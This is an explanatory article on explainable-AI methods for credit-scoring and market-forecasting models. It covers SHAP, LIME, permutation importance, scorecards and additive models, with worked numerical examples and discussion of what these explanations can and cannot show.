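# Explainable AI in financial forecasting: what explanations of trading, price-prediction and credit models can and cannot show

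## Forecasting models in finance and what it means to explain one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance is a set of methods for stating why a machine-learning model produced a particular forecast or score. A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer sets by fitting them to past data. Lenders use these models to estimate who will repay, and investors use them to forecast prices. The people responsible for the results, such as loan officers and bank supervisors, often cannot tell from the model itself why it produced a given figure. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance* (Černevičienė and Kabašinskas, 2024) reviews 138 papers from 2005 to 2022 and finds that researchers most often applied these methods to credit management, stock-price prediction and fraud detection.

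### Market models and credit models

A market-forecasting model takes in data such as past prices, trading volume, company accounts and interest rates, and predicts a number like a share's price tomorrow or its return over the next month. Each input is called a feature. A trader might buy when the forecast return exceeds the cost of trading, and a fund manager might rank 500 companies by forecast and hold the top 50. Once the forecast date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with the actual price or return.

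A credit model uses what a lender has on file about an applicant, such as income, existing debts, missed payments and the share of a credit limit in use. It estimates the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a set period, often a year. The lender refuses applicants whose probability is above a cut-off and may use the same estimate to set the interest rate for the rest. The lender has to wait to check these estimates, because a borrower can take months to default, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

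Price and return are easy to confuse. A share that closes at £100 on Monday and £102 on Tuesday has a one-day return of 2%, which is the change in price divided by the starting price. A model that repeats Monday's price as its forecast for Tuesday misses by about 2% and so appears 98% accurate, but it is useless to a trader because it always implies a return of zero. An explanation of this model would correctly identify the latest price as the feature that matters, but it would not help anyone understand the market.

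If a credit model gives an applicant a 20% probability of default, about 20 in 100 applicants with similar data should default. Many credit models calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. For 20% that is ln(0.20/0.80), or −1.39. For 10% it is −2.20, and for 50% it is zero. Log-odds can take any value, so a model can add up contributions from many features without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. But equal steps in log-odds make unequal steps in probability. Adding 0.81 turns 10% into 20%, but it turns 50% into 69% and 1% into only 2.2%. A reader told that a feature "added 0.81" therefore needs the starting probability to know how much the feature changed the predicted risk.

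Both kinds of model need a test on unseen data, because a flexible model can memorise the cases it was fitted to. Suppose a lender fits a model to 10,000 old loans and it sorts 97% of them correctly into repaid and defaulted, but only 85% of another 2,000 loans that the lender held back. The 85% is the better estimate of its accuracy on new loans. Even that may be poor, since if 90% of those 2,000 borrowers repaid, a rule that predicts repayment for everybody would be more accurate. With market data, the held-back period has to come later in time, for instance fitting on 2015 to 2022 and testing on 2023 to 2025, so that the model isn't fitted to information from the future. Luck is also a larger problem with market data. Correctly predicting the direction of a share on 53 test days out of 100 is very weak evidence of skill, because a coin would do at least as well about three times in ten.

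### Why people cannot read the models directly

The usual models for these jobs are gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant uses more than 80% of a credit limit, that ends in a number. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fits each one to the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. A neural network passes the features through layers that compute weighted sums and apply a simple non-linear function to each sum. A modest network with 50 features and two layers of 100 units has 15,301 adjustable numbers.

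The owner of either model can look up every threshold and weight and redo the calculation by hand, but this does not tell a person much. In a model of 500 trees, each six tests deep, one applicant passes through 3,000 tests. Income may appear in several hundred of them, with different thresholds and combined with different tests, so no single number represents its effect. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites work on cognitive load which suggests that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A black-box model is one whose computation is too complex for a person to follow from input to output.

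### Kinds of explanation

A firm can avoid the problem by choosing an intrinsically interpretable model, whose structure is simple enough to show how it reaches an output. The standard example in lending is the scorecard, which adds up points for each item on an application. Or the firm can keep the black box and produce a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain the finished model's output. The most common methods are SHAP, which divides an output among the features, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near one input. A third, the counterfactual explanation, finds the smallest change to the features that would have changed the output. Because post-hoc explanations are calculated separately from the output, they can be wrong about how the model produced it, a risk that scorecards avoid because the points are both the calculation and the explanation.

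Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as one applicant's score, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, credit-card use may be the most important feature across all applicants but contribute almost nothing to the score of someone who applied because of a low income. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that customers asking about their own case need local explanations, while model developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones.

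Faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation represents what the model does for a given input, is separate from plausibility, or how convincing a reader finds the explanation. Suppose a credit model gives weight to the hour at which people apply online, and the lender turns down someone who applied at three in the morning. Most readers would accept an explanation that cited high debt, though it would misdescribe the model, and would find the faithful explanation absurd because it cited the hour. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list misleading explanations that appear plausible among the known limits of post-hoc methods. Odd results are not always wrong, and they also report a point from Dutch supervisors that AI models sometimes produce unintuitive estimates of credit exposure that turn out better than those of traditional models.

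### Three questions about one refused loan

A single explanation can leave much open, as a hypothetical loan application shows. An applicant asks to borrow £8,000. The lender refuses because a gradient-boosted model estimates her probability of default at 20%, above the lender's 12% cut-off. A post-hoc method then compares her with a typical applicant, whose estimated probability is 10%, and divides the 0.81 gap in log-odds among her features.

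| Feature | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Uses 90% of her card limit | +0.50 |
| Four credit applications in three months | +0.35 |
| Eight months at current address | +0.16 |
| Income | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.81 |

Anyone with access to the model can test whether the explanation matches it, without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. According to the table, card use raised her score more than anything else. A crude test is to lower her card use from 90% to 30%, leave the rest of her data unchanged and run the model again. If the output stays at 20%, the table looks suspect but is not refuted. The trees may give a high score for either heavy card use or a burst of applications, so removing one while the other remains would change nothing.

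If the table survives every such check, the lender knows why the model gave 20% but not whether 20% is right. Testing that requires repayment records from a group of borrowers, because any one borrower with a 20% risk may either repay or default. Of 1,000 borrowers whom the model scored near 20%, about 200 should have defaulted, and if only 90 did, the model overstates the risk. A lender with a 12% cut-off will have few such borrowers on its books, so it has the least evidence about the people it turns away. The data can also be wrong. If a credit bureau attached someone else's card balance to the borrower's file, the table is accurate about the model, but the refusal is based on a mistake. The same problem arises in markets, where a faithful explanation may show that last month's return drove a forecast that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

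The applicant who receives the letter can act on only part of the explanation. She can pay down a card, but she cannot change the fact that she has been at her address for eight months. If paying down the card removed the whole 0.50, her log-odds would fall to −1.89, a probability of 13.2%. That is still above the cut-off, so removing the biggest reason for the refusal would not reverse it. This calculation also assumes that her score would drop by exactly the amount in the table, which a feature attribution does not guarantee. A counterfactual would serve her better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for lay readers and give the example of a mortgage that the lender would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. A validator inside the bank may instead want to know whether the model relies on a feature that the lender is about to stop collecting, and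 for that he needs a global explanation of the model.

### What official bodies mean by explainability

Regulators and international bodies do not agree on which of these matters the word "explainability" covers. US regulatory agencies, quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". Under the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, people affected by an outcome should be able to understand from easy-to-follow information how the system arrived at it. A technical file that no applicant could read might meet the American definition but would fail the OECD's, and neither definition requires the model to be right about the borrower.

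Sources disagree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for the extent to which people can explain why a model gave an output, and "interpretability" for the extent to which they can understand how its inner workings produced it. The US standards institute NIST reverses the terms, using "explainability" for the how and "interpretability" for the why. Černevičienė and Kabašinskas use the two words interchangeably. A bank that promises its supervisor an "interpretable" model has therefore promised little unless it defines the term. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also doubt that a model can be classed simply as explainable or not, and expect supervisors to conclude in many cases that a model is explainable "to a certain extent".

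### How widely firms use these models and explanations

The newest large survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a press account of the results, 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warn that the surveys differ in respondents and scope, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The 86% is also a poor guide to the use of forecasting models because it covers every sort of AI, and generative AI (systems that write text or code, for example) made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a more specific figure for credit, with 54% of financial firms having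 AI for credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond. In the same survey, 56% of regulators named opacity and lack of explainability as a top risk.

Bankers seem more relaxed about transparency. FT Longitude, a research firm, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, and 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). The technology companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey, and the 63% figure doesn't show how many executives would actually make that trade.

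Many firms do not own the models they would have to explain. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey, and that 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on adopting them. Members of an advisory group also noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that suppliers can change a product at short notice. An explanation that a bank checked against one version may not hold for the next.

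Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that feature importance (a ranking of features by how much the model relies on them) and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods among firms in the UK survey's 2024 round. Academic practice is similar, with most of the papers that Černevičienė and Kabašinskas reviewed using feature importance, SHAP or methods that extract rules from a model.

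## How SHAP, LIME and permutation importance compute their answers

SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all amount to running a trained model on altered data and recording how the results change. They differ in which data they alter, what they replace the original values with and how they reduce the results to one number per feature. Two correct calculations on the same model can disagree because people made different choices on these points.

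### SHAP: dividing one output among the features

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members when what each member adds depends on who has already joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of the rule to explain models and named their version SHAP. In SHAP, the members are the model's features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its output for a reference.

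Take a credit model with two yes-or-no features, high utilisation (the applicant uses most of a card limit) and a missed payment.

| Applicant has | Log-odds of default | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| High utilisation only | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Missed payment only | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Both | +0.5 | 62.2% |

High utilisation alone adds 1 and a missed payment alone adds 1.5, but the two together add 3.5. The extra 1 is an interaction, because it appears only when both features are present. Suppose the applicant has both and the reference has neither. To divide the 3.5, start from the reference and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. If utilisation goes first it adds 1, and the missed payment then adds 2.5. If the missed payment goes first it adds 1.5, and utilisation then adds 2. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so Shapley's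 rule averages them:

- Utilisation: (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5
- Missed payment: (2.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.0

The baseline of −3 plus 1.5 plus 2.0 gives 0.5, the model's output for this applicant. Her probability of default is 62%, compared with 4.7% for the reference.

For any number of features the rule is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and d is the number of features. The sum Σ runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. The model's output is v(S) when only the features in S take the applicant's values, and v(S ∪ {i}) when feature i does too. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds to S. In the first bracket, |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come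 before i in a random order of all the features. With four features, the empty set has a weight of 1/4, and each of the three sets containing one other feature has a weight of 1/12. Each position that i can take in the order therefore has a total weight of 1/4.

The formula leaves open how to handle features outside S, and most models cannot run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known values. That average is hard to estimate, so they also allow a shortcut that draws the missing features from reference data independently of the known ones. When features are correlated, this can create applicants who could not exist. In a linear model, the shortcut reduces the sum for each feature to its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If each percentage point of utilisation adds 0.02 to the log-odds and average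 utilisation is 40%, then utilisation contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 for an applicant at 90%.

The result is one signed number per feature, in the units of the model's output. For a forecast of next week's household electricity use, *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives as a typical result +0.23 for last week's use, −0.15 for the week of the year and +0.08 for the number of holidays. The units can be confusing in credit models. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the library's default output for a classifier built with XGBoost, a common gradient-boosting package, is in log-odds, so the contributions don't add up to the predicted probability. The library can also divide the probability itself among the features. In the example, that gives 25.6 percentage points to utilisation and 31.9 to the missed payment, which together account for the rise from 4.7%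 to 62.2%.

### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one to meet four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out in a survey of attribution methods:

- **Efficiency.** The contributions add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that always add the same amount receive the same contribution.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never changes the output receives zero.
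- **Additivity.** If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties of their own. Local accuracy requires the baseline plus the contributions to equal the model's output exactly. A validator can check this sum, and the SHAP library does so by default, but the check is weak because any numbers with the right total would pass, including a table with all 3.5 assigned to utilisation. Missingness requires an absent feature to have a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, that feature's contribution does not fall.

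A simpler method for explaining tree models lacks consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the example of a tree that scores disease risk at 80 for patients with both fever and cough and at 0 for everyone else, with an average of 20. The simpler method follows a patient down the tree and credits each test with the change in the average score. For a patient with both symptoms, fever gets 20 because the tree tests it first, and cough gets 40. They then alter the tree so that cough adds a further 10 to the score, which moves cough to the top of the tree. The simpler method cuts cough's credit from 40 to 25, even though cough now matters more. SHAP gives fever and cough 30 each in the original tree, and raises cough to 35 in the altered one.

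Splitting an interaction evenly is a convention, though apparently a natural one. When Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the original tree and asked them to divide the rise from 20 to 80, the most common answer was an equal split. This small test on a tiny tree supports the plausibility of the convention but has no bearing on faithfulness, since the arithmetic is exact either way. An analyst who wants to see the interaction separately can compute SHAP interaction values, introduced in the same paper. In the credit example, these are 1.0 for utilisation alone, 1.5 for the missed payment alone and 1.0 for the pair. The plain SHAP values of 1.5 and 2.0 don't show that more than a quarter of the gap exists only because the two occur together.

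### The reference is a choice

Now suppose the reference applicant already has a missed payment, while the model, the applicant and her 62% risk stay the same. The baseline rises from −3 to −1.5, so the gap to explain shrinks from 3.5 to 2. Switching the missed payment to the applicant's value changes nothing, because the reference has the same value, so the missed payment gets 0. Switching utilisation adds 2 in either order, so utilisation gets 2.

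| Reference applicant | Baseline | Utilisation | Missed payment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | −3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Both rows are faithful to the model. Her missed payment is the larger reason she looks riskier than someone with a clean record, but it explains none of the difference between her and someone who has also missed a payment. The uniqueness proof does not determine which row to report, because it applies only after someone has chosen v(S).

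Analysts usually compare an applicant with many people at once, so the SHAP values depend on who is in the reference group. By additivity, the values for a group of 100 are the averages of those from 100 separate comparisons. If all 100 have low utilisation and 20 of them have a missed payment, both features get exactly 1.6. The missed payment gets the larger value if fewer than 20 have one, and utilisation does if more than 20 do. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a reversal of this kind in simulated credit records, where a different comparison group of approved applicants changed an applicant's leading factor from delinquency to revolving credit.

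The SHAP library's tool for tree models uses a reference even if the analyst doesn't choose one. The analyst can supply a background dataset, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random samples. Otherwise, the tool uses the number of training cases that went down each branch. For a lender, those cases are past borrowers, who may be quite different from current applicants.

Converting a SHAP baseline from log-odds to a probability does not generally give the average default rate, and the result may not match any figure in the lender's records. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the average of the two probabilities is 74%.

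In market forecasting, changing the reference forecast can reverse the sign of the contributions' total. Suppose a model forecasts a monthly return of 1.0% for a share. If the reference is the model's average forecast for the share over ten years, 0.3%, the contributions must add up to +0.7 points, and they explain why the forecast is high. If the reference is last month's forecast of 1.5%, they must add up to −0.5 points, and they explain why the forecast fell.

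### What the sum costs, and how TreeSHAP shortens it

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every possible set of features. Two features make four sets, as in the table of applicants above, and 20 make just over a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. A model with 50 features would have about 1.1 quadrillion sets, and the software would have to average over the reference data for each one.

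The software can instead sample some orders at random, add the features in each order and average each feature's contributions. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. This method works for any model, including one that the analyst can query but not inspect.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, is a much better method for tree models. For example, a tree might test for a missed payment and then for high utilisation, with the same four outputs as before, and 80% of the borrowers in its training data might have no missed payment. To find v for the set containing only utilisation, the algorithm follows both branches of the missed-payment test, because that feature is absent from the set, but only the applicant's branch at each utilisation test. It then weights the two results by the share of training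 borrowers in each missed-payment branch: 0.8 × (−2.0) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −1.5.

Repeating this for every set would still take time that grows exponentially with the number of features. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once. At each branch it records the proportion of all possible sets that would lead there, with a separate entry for each set size because the Shapley weights depend on size. At each leaf it uses these proportions to calculate the features' contributions. This works because only the features on the path to a leaf affect how much of a set arrives there. In a tree six tests deep, that is at most six features, however many the whole model uses. A boosted model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so by additivity its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values.

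TreeSHAP reduces the number of steps from roughly T × L × 2^M to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, M the number of features and D the depth of the trees. For a model with 500 trees of depth 6 and 50 features, that is about 1.2 million steps instead of 36 billion billion. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction took 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes a version whose steps grow with D instead of D², which helps with deep trees.

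TreeSHAP is exact, but only for a given treatment of absent features. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that two algorithms share the name and differ in this treatment. The conditional one uses the training counts, as in the calculation above, while the interventional one fills in values from a background dataset. Two banks could therefore run "exact TreeSHAP" on the same model and applicant and report different contributions.

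### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The simple model that LIME fits near the input is the g that minimises:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The black box is f and the input is x. L measures how badly g imitates f by summing πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over many altered inputs z. The weight πₓ(z) is larger for altered inputs closer to x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting g to K features.

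LIME describes the input as a list of parts that are either present or absent. It keeps a random number of randomly chosen parts, replaces the rest and runs the model being explained on the result. After a few thousand repetitions, it weights each altered input by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then selects K of the parts with lasso, a form of regression that drops weak ones, and fits a weighted linear regression to those, using the coefficients as the explanation.

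These steps all involve choices, and the credit example shows the effect of one of them, the kernel width. Each of the two features either keeps its value or is reset to the reference value, so there are only four possible inputs. The table below gives each input's weight in the regression, assuming each input is counted once before weighting and D is the straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros.

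| Method | Utilisation | Missed payment | Fitted output for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, σ = 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.48 | 0.50 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 0.43 |
| LIME, σ = 5 | 1.51 | 2.01 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

With a narrow kernel, the regression in effect uses only the applicant and the versions of her with one feature reset. Resetting either feature also removes the interaction, so both get full credit for it and the weights add up to 4.46, although the gap is only 3.5. A wide kernel gives weights close to the SHAP values, but the fitted output for the applicant is then 0.26, while the black box gives 0.5. The explanation also depends on K and the reset values. With K set to 1, LIME would report the missed payment and leave out utilisation. If the reset value for the missed payment were "yes", LIME would show no effect for that feature, for the same reason that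 SHAP gave it zero.

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP values solve the same kind of regression with a particular set of weights and no penalty, a method they call Kernel SHAP. It puts the most weight on sets with very few or nearly all of the features, and infinite weight on the empty and full sets, which forces the fit through the baseline and the actual output. They argue that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and violate local accuracy, consistency or both. This criticism is fair if the aim is to account for a whole score, but a user who wants to know how the model responds close to a particular applicant may not mind that LIME's weights don't add up.

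LIME is easy to run on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained predictions from random forests (models that average many decision trees) of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, but one image classifier took about ten minutes per explanation. They acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the black box's outputs on the samples. Random sampling also makes the explanations vary. They describe LIME as fairly robust to this because it weights samples by distance, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling of neighbours among several uncertainties in LIME that users should not overlook.

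For forecasts, "nearby" is also hard to define. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, point out that it could mean neighbouring dates or dates with similar past values. They also warn that random noise can produce inputs that no market could have generated. Some methods reduce this problem by altering whole time windows at once.

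A faithful explanation can reveal a problem that a model's accuracy hides. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so relying on it didn't lower the measured accuracy. A lender could have the same problem if, say, one branch office filled in a field differently and also happened to make worse loans.

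### Permutation importance: what the model needs for its accuracy

SHAP and LIME values can be computed without knowing whether the borrower repaid or the share rose, but permutation importance needs those outcomes. The software measures the model's average error (its loss) on a set of past cases, shuffles one feature's values among the cases while leaving everything else unchanged, and measures the loss again. Shuffling utilisation, for example, keeps the overall spread of values but breaks the link between a borrower's utilisation and whether that borrower defaulted.

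Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any model and called the measure model reliance:

Model reliance = loss with the feature shuffled / original loss

If a lender's model has an average loss of 0.20 on held-out loans and 0.26 after an analyst shuffles utilisation, its reliance on utilisation is 0.26/0.20, or 1.3. A value of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss. Fisher and colleagues note that values below 1 are possible, for instance if the model treats a feature as raising risk when the feature lowers it. Some analysts report the difference, here 0.06, instead of the ratio.

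Permutation importance takes little computation. With 50 features, 2,000 held-out loans and ten shuffles per feature, it needs a million runs of the model in total. Because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance, Fisher and colleagues also give a version that pairs every case with every other, but for 2,000 loans that takes about four million runs per feature. An alternative that swaps values between two halves of the data takes only 2,000 runs per feature. Shuffling has the same weakness as drawing absent features independently, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that it misleads when flexible models use correlated features.

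Permutation importance and SHAP can give completely different answers about the same model. Suppose a model forecasts a return of +0.5% on odd dates and −0.5% on even dates, while actual returns average zero, have a standard deviation of 2% and are unrelated to the date. SHAP correctly attributes every forecast entirely to the date, because the model uses nothing else. But the date doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, so the expected squared error is 4.25 both before and after shuffling the dates (4 from the returns and 0.25 from the useless forecasts). The reliance, which is the ratio of the two errors, is therefore 1.

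If the odd-and-even pattern the model learned was an accident of its training data, shuffling the date in that data would raise the error and make the date look useful. This is a reason to use held-out data, as Breiman did. Fisher and colleagues show that training data can also work, given enough of it and a restricted enough class of models, but a flexible model fitted to a short price history hardly meets those conditions.

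Permutation importance is also a global measure, so a past bankruptcy will rank low if only one applicant in a thousand has one, even if it was the whole reason that person was refused. A bank therefore can't use a permutation ranking to tell an applicant why it turned her down. Averaging absolute SHAP values over many cases is a common way to get a global ranking, but it doesn't measure accuracy either. In the example above, it would put the date at the top. To measure how much each feature contributes to accuracy, the analyst has to divide the model's loss, rather than its output, among the features. The SHAP library offers this for tree models, and Sarpong and Commey describe a global version called SAGE.

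### None of the numbers is the effect of a change

All three methods compare a model's results on real and altered data. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between one model output and a reference output. A LIME weight is the feature's slope in a simple model that imitates the original near one input. Permutation importance is the accuracy the model loses when the feature's values are shuffled. None of these methods estimates what would happen to a borrower or a market if the feature itself changed.

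As with the refused loan, a feature's SHAP value can differ from the change in the score when that feature changes. If the applicant in the two-feature example pays off her card, the model's log-odds fall by 2.0, from 0.5 to −1.5, although utilisation's SHAP value is 1.5. The lender can get the right figure by running the model again with low utilisation, which gives a default probability of 18%.

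Her actual risk may not fall to 18%. Suppose her card balance grew because her employer cut her hours, and a relative then lends her the money to clear it. Her score improves, but she earns the same and owes the same, so her chance of defaulting may hardly have changed. García-García and colleagues make the same point with a model that predicts more crime where there are more police. The prediction may be accurate because forces send officers to troubled areas, but cutting police numbers because of it would be disastrous.

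The name "interventional SHAP" makes it easy to mistake attributions for causal effects, but the method changes only the numbers that go into the model, not the borrower's circumstances. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which analysts rarely state and which hold even more rarely. García-García and colleagues describe a variant, causal Shapley values, that builds in those assumptions. It requires a diagram of which features cause which, and people in economics often disagree about that.

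## Models that can be read directly

A lender that uses a scorecard does not need SHAP or LIME to find out why an applicant scored badly, because a clerk could add up the score by hand. Shallow decision trees and additive models can also be read directly. Such a reading is always faithful to the model, though a reader who takes one number out of context can still misunderstand it. Lenders and researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using these models.

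### Scorecards

To build a scorecard, an analyst divides each feature into bands and measures how well each band separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The usual measure is the weight of evidence (WoE), which Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, define as:

WoE = ln[ (g / G) / (b / B) ]

Here g and b are the numbers of borrowers in the band who repaid and who defaulted, and G and B are the same counts for all borrowers. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 borrowers, 9,000 of whom repaid.

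| Card use | Repaid | Defaulted | Default rate | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 5,400 | 300 | 5.3% | +0.69 | +16 |
| 30% to 80% | 2,700 | 400 | 12.9% | −0.29 | −7 |
| Over 80% | 900 | 300 | 25.0% | −1.10 | −25 |

The bottom band for card use contains 10% of the borrowers who repaid and 30% of those who defaulted, so its weight of evidence is ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10. The analyst then fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature's weight of evidence by a coefficient and adds the results to get the log-odds of repayment. If the coefficient for card use is 0.8, being in this band changes the log-odds by −0.88. Lenders usually convert log-odds to points. If 20 points double the odds of repayment, one unit of log-odds is worth 20/ln 2, or 28.9 points, and being in this band lowers the applicant's score by 25 points. The full score is a starting number plus the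 points for each feature.

The coefficient adjusts for overlap between features. If card use were the only feature, the coefficient would be 1, because a band's weight of evidence is already the difference between its log-odds of repayment and those of all borrowers. A coefficient of 0.8 usually means that other features carry some of the same information as card use.

On the scorecard, an applicant who moves from the bottom band to the top one gains 41 points, whatever else is in her file. A SHAP value from a boosted model doesn't guarantee a fixed effect like this. But fixed points also make the scorecard rigid. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that 85% card use gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. They propose a conditional weight of evidence that depends on the rest of the record. They also put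 defaulters in the numerator of the weight-of-evidence ratio, which reverses the signs.

### Trees and rules

Software grows a decision tree by trying every feature and threshold, keeping the test that best separates defaulters from the rest, and repeating the search within each branch. A common way to score a test is by how much it reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. Entropy is 0 if everyone in the group had the same outcome and 1 if half defaulted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.72. A test for a missed payment puts 200 borrowers in one branch and 800 in the other, with 100 defaulters in each. The average entropy, weighted by branch size, falls to 0.63, and the software compares this reduction with those from all the other possible tests.

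A decision tree three tests deep sorts borrowers into at most eight groups, and a person can read all of it. A tree ten tests deep can have up to 1,024 groups. An applicant can still follow the ten tests applied to her, but nobody could take in the whole model.

Many comparisons of readable models use data from the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran in 2018. The data are anonymised applications for home-equity lines of credit (HELOC), which are loans secured on a house. According to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), there are 10,459 applications with 23 features, and 52.2% of the applicants were at least 90 days late with a payment in the first 24 months. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, note that the applicants had been screened in advance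 to find risky ones, by a rule that FICO did not publish. Studies still use the data, for instance *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), but the results may not carry over to a lender whose default rate is 5%.

IBM researchers entered FICO's challenge with a model made of two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that it was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO judged usefulness as well as accuracy. It gave data scientists the explanations without the models' predictions, asked them to work out the predictions, and based 70% of the score on how accurate they were and 30% on how fast.

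### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A generalised additive model keeps the scorecard's structure but gives each feature a curve instead of a set of bands:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Here b is a constant, and each curve f can bend to fit the data. A reader can plot the curve for card use and read off how much an applicant's 90% adds to her log-odds. This number is exact because the model uses it in its own calculation, but it depends on a reference point. Software usually shifts each curve to average zero over the training data, so a contribution of +0.5 means that her card use adds 0.5 more to her log-odds than card use adds on average for the borrowers in that data.

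Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine fits these curves by gradient boosting, using small trees that are each limited to one feature. The software takes the features in turn, fitting a tree to the remaining errors and adding a small fraction of its output to the model, for up to thousands of rounds. It can then add up all the card-use trees into one step-shaped curve, and do the same for every other feature. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), the result is about as accurate as XGBoost.

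A plain additive model cannot represent interactions, such as the extra risk in the two-feature credit example when high utilisation and a missed payment occur together. The explainable boosting machine therefore looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors and adds a term for each chosen pair, which a reader can view as a heat map. Researchers call additive models with pair terms GA²Ms.

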